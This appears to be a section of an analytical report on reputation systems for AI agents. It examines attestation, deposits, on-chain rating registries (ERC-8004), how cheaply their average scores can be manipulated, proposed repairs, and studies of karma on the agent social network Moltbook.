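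An identity on a blockchain usually depends on a secret key. A valid signature shows that the signer has the same key as before. It doesn't show that the agent's software is the same, or that the operator hasn't sold the key to somebody who wants to exploit the agent's good record.

Attestation can detect some changes to an agent's software. When a program starts, a protected chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it. The buyer compares this fingerprint with the one linked to the agent's record. If the fingerprint also covers the agent's instructions, the buyer can check whether they have changed but can't read them, which would suit operators that want to keep their instructions secret.

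In the earlier example, suppose attestation catches nine out of ten replacements. If the fingerprint matches, the chance that the operator has replaced the seller falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the buyer's expected gain rises from 6.9 to about 17.5.

Several gaps remain. Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's computers, so a fingerprint of the agent's own code doesn't show whether that model has changed. An agent may also act differently because of something in its memory or on a web page it has just read. Every legitimate update changes the fingerprint, so buyers need a rule for how much of the old record still applies. Buyers also have to trust the chip's maker. As Douceur points out, identity schemes that rely on keys built into hardware depend on a central authority, even if their designers don't present them that way.

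### Receipts and deposits

A marketplace can require agents to prove they paid for something before it accepts their reviews. This stops a stranger from inventing reviews for free, but a seller can still create its own buyers and pay itself, losing only the transaction fee on each false review. If the marketplace takes a 5 per cent commission, 20 false sales at $100 each cost the seller $100 in total. Giving more weight to expensive deals makes false reviews costlier, but it also makes honest trade more expensive.

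Reports from genuine buyers can also be wrong. A dishonest buyer can complain about good work, and a careless one may praise faulty data it never checked.

A deposit gives an operator something to lose even if the operator can discard the agent. But it protects buyers only if it covers all the orders that the seller could fail to deliver at once. A seller that deposits 20 and accepts ten prepaid orders worth 10 each can deliver nothing, keep the 100 and lose only the 20. The marketplace therefore has to reserve part of the deposit for each open order.

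Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports an experiment that suggests language models use agreed payments more easily than reputations. Six models played several games in which each agent gains by defecting. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone gets the cooperative outcome.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| No help with cooperation | 0.07 |
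| Records of a partner's recent dealings | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A third party that can choose for the players | 0.70 |
| Agreed payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

Tewolde suggests that an agreed payment makes the new incentives explicit, while an agent that sees a record has to interpret it and decide how to respond. Adding the records of earlier partners may have made this harder, even though assessment rules such as simple standing need that information. The agents also had no way to agree on an assessment rule. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each arrangement and better versions could change the ranking.

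The comparison probably also favours agreed payments because the rules of a game define exactly what each player did. In the market for weather data, somebody has to decide whether the data was good before the seller loses its deposit.

### Costs to privacy and honest newcomers

A lasting identity helps buyers recognise a cheat, but it also lets others track an honest agent's activity. A company's purchasing records, for example, could reveal its suppliers and plans. AgentValve stores its trust links on a public ledger, so anyone can see which agents trust each other and how much.

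Using a different name in each market would make this tracking harder, but it would also let a cheat start again in every market with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick discuss a compromise in which participants receive a free name that they can't replace. An authority could check each operator once and issue it one name per market, using standard encryption to keep the operator's identity private. An operator that cheated would keep its bad record in that market, although participants in other markets wouldn't see it. All of its agents in one market would also have to share the name, so the record would describe the operator rather than any single agent.

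Most of these protections burden newcomers, but in different ways. An agent loses a $5 fee even if it never cheats, while an honest agent eventually gets a $5 deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. Both exclude anyone who can't raise the $5. Paying dues requires no money in advance, but the newcomer has to work on poor terms for a while. Certification may be free for the operator, who must still give personal or company details to an authority.

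AgentValve's fee is easier for small sellers to afford because the seller can choose the amount. A new seller of 24-cent weather reports could pay 24 cents, enough to support one sale at a time, and gain more trust each time a buyer reports success. But a new seller of $10,000 research projects would have to pay $10,000 to make its first full-price sale, or begin with much smaller jobs that give little evidence of whether it can be trusted with a large one.

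## Records from deployed agent registries and networks

Two public systems that opened in January 2026 record what agents do and how others rate them. ERC-8004 is a set of registries where agents can list themselves and receive ratings. Moltbook is a social network whose members are software agents. Researchers have collected records from both, though neither system was built as an experiment.

### How a rating reaches the ledger

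The ERC-8004 registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other ledgers, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Each registry is a smart contract, a program on the ledger that anyone can use by sending it a transaction. The sender pays a small fee, called gas, and appears only as an address, which works like an account number. One person can create any number of addresses.

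The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its services. The number is a token that the owner can sell. The reputation registry stores ratings under that number, so whoever buys the token also gets the existing ratings.

Suppose a buyer has received its weather records and wants to rate the seller 95 out of 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study of the live registries by Xiong, Li and colleagues, describes the steps:

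1. The buyer sends the contract the seller's number, the value 95, the number of decimal places (here 0) and two tags, such as "quality", that name what the value measures.
2. The contract rejects the rating if it comes from the seller's owner or an authorised operator. It doesn't check whether the buyer bought anything.
3. The contract stores the value and tags. It also logs a link to a file kept elsewhere, in which the buyer can describe the job and cite a payment.
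4. The buyer can later revoke the rating, which marks it without deleting it, and anyone can add a reply.
5. The next buyer asks the contract for a summary. It chooses which reviewers and tags to count, and the contract returns the average.

In the 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues, a seller had to authorise a buyer's feedback when it accepted the buyer's job. This tied each rating to an accepted job but also let sellers choose who could rate them. The live contract has no such step, so sellers can't block critics, but reviewers can rate a seller they have never dealt with.

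### Who has registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three ledgers up to 13 May 2026, covering about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
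| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row probably overstates the number of working agents, because a file can list a service that no longer responds. Most of the other registrations are placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents have no link to a registration file. The same description of a trading agent appears for 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

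Placeholders aren't necessarily dishonest. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for others, received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But a buyer can't use the number of registered agents to judge how many sellers it can choose from.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations, which 394 owners made within eight hours. Only 72 of these agents had a registration file that Liu could retrieve and read. The 10,000 agents later received 980 ratings, 66 per cent of them from a single address.

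Reviewers seem to rate agents regardless of whether they exist. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents have no link to a registration file, so a reader can't tell from the registry what they do or how to reach them.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of them.

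An average rating is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. If one buyer gives a seller 5 out of 5 and another gives it 60 out of 100, the contract returns an average of 32.5. Counting only ratings with the same tag doesn't solve this, because reviewers on Ethereum use the tag "review" for both scales. On Base, 730 ratings are amounts of revenue, mostly in the hundreds or thousands. The standard allows this so that developers can record whatever they find useful.

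A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score at will. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*. Their total is *nm*, so one more rating *v* makes the average (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). An attacker who wants the average to be τ therefore submits

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

If an agent has nine ratings that average 80, a tenth rating of 180 raises the average to 90, and a tenth rating of −720 lowers it to 0. The contract accepts either value because its only limit on ratings is a 39-digit number. The most-rated agent in the data has 1,552 ratings that average 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to 0.

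If the contract capped ratings at 100, the attacker would need *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) extra ratings of 100, rounded up, or nine in the example. But most agents have few ratings, so the median agent needs only one to reach an average of 90. Depending on the ledger, 68 to 88 per cent of agents need five or fewer.

Each rating must also reflect a real dealing, but hardly any include evidence of one, as the table shows. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses. This doesn't prove that the rest invented their ratings, because a reviewer may have paid from another address or used a free service. Some popular tags, such as "reachable", describe tests that don't require a purchase. Still, a reader can't distinguish a rating based on such a test from an invented one.

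Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn. The median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 ranges from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median received was $0.70, or 259 times the cost there. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. But one extra sale at the average x402 price of 24 cents would cover the median cost on any of the three ledgers, provided that some buyer relies on the average score.

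In the standard's 2025 draft, outside services were expected to do most of the scoring, and the live version warns against averaging over all reviewers. A buyer that counts only reviewers it already trusts is safe from the attacks above, but it needs a way to find such reviewers. EigenTrust addressed this problem with pre-trusted agents. Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

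### Testing the count of coordinated reviewers

Xiong and colleagues estimate how many reviewers work together by tracing where each reviewer's first funds came from. A new address can't pay gas fees until somebody sends it currency. If two reviewers' first funds lead back to the same address, directly or through other reviewers, the method groups them and flags both.

Flagging reviewers whose first funds came from the same address can flag people who have no connection to each other. Two people who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new addresses may both receive their first funds from an address that belongs to the exchange. The same could happen to customers of a company that sets up agents and pays their first fees. The published method excludes funding from smart contracts, but its description includes no exclusion for exchanges and no test of how often it flags unrelated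 reviewers.

The payment data are another reason for caution, because the method flags 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that cite a payment. Xiong and colleagues infer that citing a payment is no evidence that a rating is genuine. But 668 of the 770 ratings cite payments into the escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a marketplace for agents, so at least 611 of those 668 were flagged. Sellers may have bought from themselves, or reviewers may have copied details of other people's payments from the public ledger. The method may also have flagged real customers. Because it flags nine reviewers in ten, it can't do much to separate good reviewers from bad.

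Rating and transaction patterns add to the evidence of coordination from shared funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder submitted roughly three quarters of all ratings. They rated 312 agents repeatedly, and 73 per cent of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. The main method leaves out funding from smart contracts, so it can miss groups like this one.

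The coordinated reviewers' motives are less clear. If sellers were buying praise, removing the flagged ratings should lower scores. On Ethereum, removing them lowers scores by a median of 11 points among agents that still have other ratings, but on BNB Smart Chain it raises scores by 9 points, and on Base it hardly changes them. Some of these ratings may come from automated services that score every agent they find, which would make them repetitive but not dishonest.

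The funding figures are therefore rough estimates and could be too high or too low. Even without them, there is a strong case against relying on the average rating, because anyone can add a rating for a few cents.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations, two of which would make the records easier to interpret. One is that search tools hide agents that don't pass a standard activity test. The other is that the contract enforce a fixed unit and range for each tag.

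The registry would also replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed average, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median stops the attack that uses a single extreme value, but not an attacker with many addresses. In the earlier example, suppose all nine honest ratings are 80. Adding nine ratings of 100 would raise the median to 90 and cost about 2.4 cents in total on Base.

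The remaining three recommendations deal with who can influence a score:

- Each rating would have to cite a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too strict at first, the registry would at least count such ratings separately.
- Influence would cost more as the stakes rise. A reviewer might put down a deposit that it loses if somebody successfully disputes its rating, or its weight might depend on how much it has paid.
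- The registry would group reviewers by source of funds or by a verified identity, then cap the influence of each group.

A cap based on funding would have the same weakness as the count of coordinated reviewers, because it could make thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange share a single reviewer's influence. Verified identities avoid this problem but reduce privacy, as described earlier.

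*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's identities on different ledgers, so that a penalty on one would also apply on the others, even if the agent's owner later removed the link. Reputations don't currently carry over between ledgers. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.05). They advise fixing the ratings on each ledger before combining them, since someone could manipulate a combined score through the weakest ledger.

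Developers of the AgentChain project say in the standard's public discussion thread that they have built an adapter that would record the outcome of a dispute in both the reputation registry and the validation registry, which is for independent checks of an agent's work. A rating would then be based on a ruling about the work instead of one reviewer's word. As of 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had seen no working validation registry on any of the three ledgers.

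### Whether ratings affect what agents buy

ACP is closer to a working market than the registries are, because its buyers pay for specific jobs. If reputation matters there, well-rated sellers should win more jobs.

The public ledger makes this hard to test. Xiong and colleagues explain that every buyer pays into the same escrow and the payment carries no job number. Sellers also collect their money at undeclared addresses, so an observer can't reliably connect an agent's ratings with its sales.

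Even with that connection, the ledger wouldn't show which scores the buyer had seen, because reading a score leaves no record. The buyer may also have used an outside service such as Helixa, which ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Xiong and colleagues leave open whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money. To find out, a marketplace would have to log which sellers and scores it displayed before each purchase.

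### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote. Each account has a public karma score, meant to summarize how others have received its contributions. Agents don't exchange money on the site, so a high score can at most attract attention.

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, interpret karma as a sign of trust. In a sample of 3,050 posts, accounts with more karma tended to have more followers (correlation 0.43). They conclude that agents prefer to follow others with a record of approval, and call this "agent-native trust".

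Karma accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in followers, and the correlation doesn't show which came first. An account that many agents see will collect both votes and followers, whether or not anyone trusts it.

A much larger study found no such relationship. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 108,490 profiles over 40 days, and report a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers. The account with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that such accounts gained their karma by means other than taking part.

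A handful of such accounts may explain why the two studies disagree. The median account had 1 point, so a few with hundreds of thousands can hide a relationship that holds among the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that an author's karma and follower count were the two best predictors of whether a post got a response, so these two measures may well be related among ordinary accounts.

Neither correlation shows whether agents with high karma are reliable. To test that, researchers would have to compare karma with how often an agent keeps its agreements, but Moltbook doesn't record agreements.

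Votes are also scarce and concentrated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes and a post's length hardly predicted its votes. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured concentration over the first 12 days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a few prominent hubs and little two-way exchange.

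Moltbook's public data include the number of votes but not who cast them, so an outsider can't discount votes from accounts that belong to the same operator. A buyer could in principle do this with ratings in ERC-8004.

For reputation to encourage good conduct, agents also have to respond to it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether votes influence what an agent writes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular, and measured whether its next ten posts were closer in content to the popular ones. Repeating the calculation with randomly shuffled votes gave nearly the same results, so the votes had no detectable effect. The most influential accounts also changed from day to day.

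Most Moltbook agents have nothing to gain from karma, whereas a selfish seller that wanted customers would try to learn what earns approval. The result therefore doesn't show that agents would ignore a reputation that brought them income.

Karma may have had some effect on whom agents responded to. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 95.8 per cent of posts by accounts with more than 1,000 karma drew a response. But accounts with negative karma also drew responses more often than average, and the site shows highly rated posts first, so the agents may have just answered whatever was at the top of the page.

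### How far people drive the accounts

A person has to install the software that connects an agent to Moltbook, then confirm the account by email and with a post on X. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agent then fetches and follows a list of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes. The operator can also tell the agent what to write.

Some of what looks like social behaviour on Moltbook comes from the site's instructions. For much of the period, Moltbook gave agents a list of steps that included checking for posts and perhaps commenting, but not voting. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook added upvoting to the list. A lack of votes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents disliked what they read.

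Some accounts are plainly automated. The busiest one in a sample of persistent accounts acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. A person could not type that fast, but a person may still have written the script and chosen the message.

Price and colleagues conclude that public data can't show how much comes from people and how much from the agents. They also cite a Reuters report that a security flaw in the site's first days implied the site did little or nothing to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Li, Li and Zhou assume that no people take part. If people wrote some posts or steered the votes, those records are partly evidence about people.

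### Whether agents would cooperate without ratings

Every order in such records was open to rating, so the records can't show how many orders the same sellers would deliver if nobody rated them, even if every rating is honest and every delivery is proven.

Comparing a marketplace that has ratings with one that doesn't is little help, since cheats may prefer the one without.

A marketplace could measure how much ratings affect delivery by telling sellers, before some randomly chosen orders, that nobody will rate the result. If sellers delivered 95 per cent of rated orders and 60 per cent of unrated ones, the effect of ratings would be 35 percentage points. The marketplace would have to refund buyers whose orders failed, which is cheap at 24 cents each. It would also have to convince sellers that the orders really were unrated, because a seller that suspected a test would deliver to protect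 its reputation and so look more trustworthy than it is.
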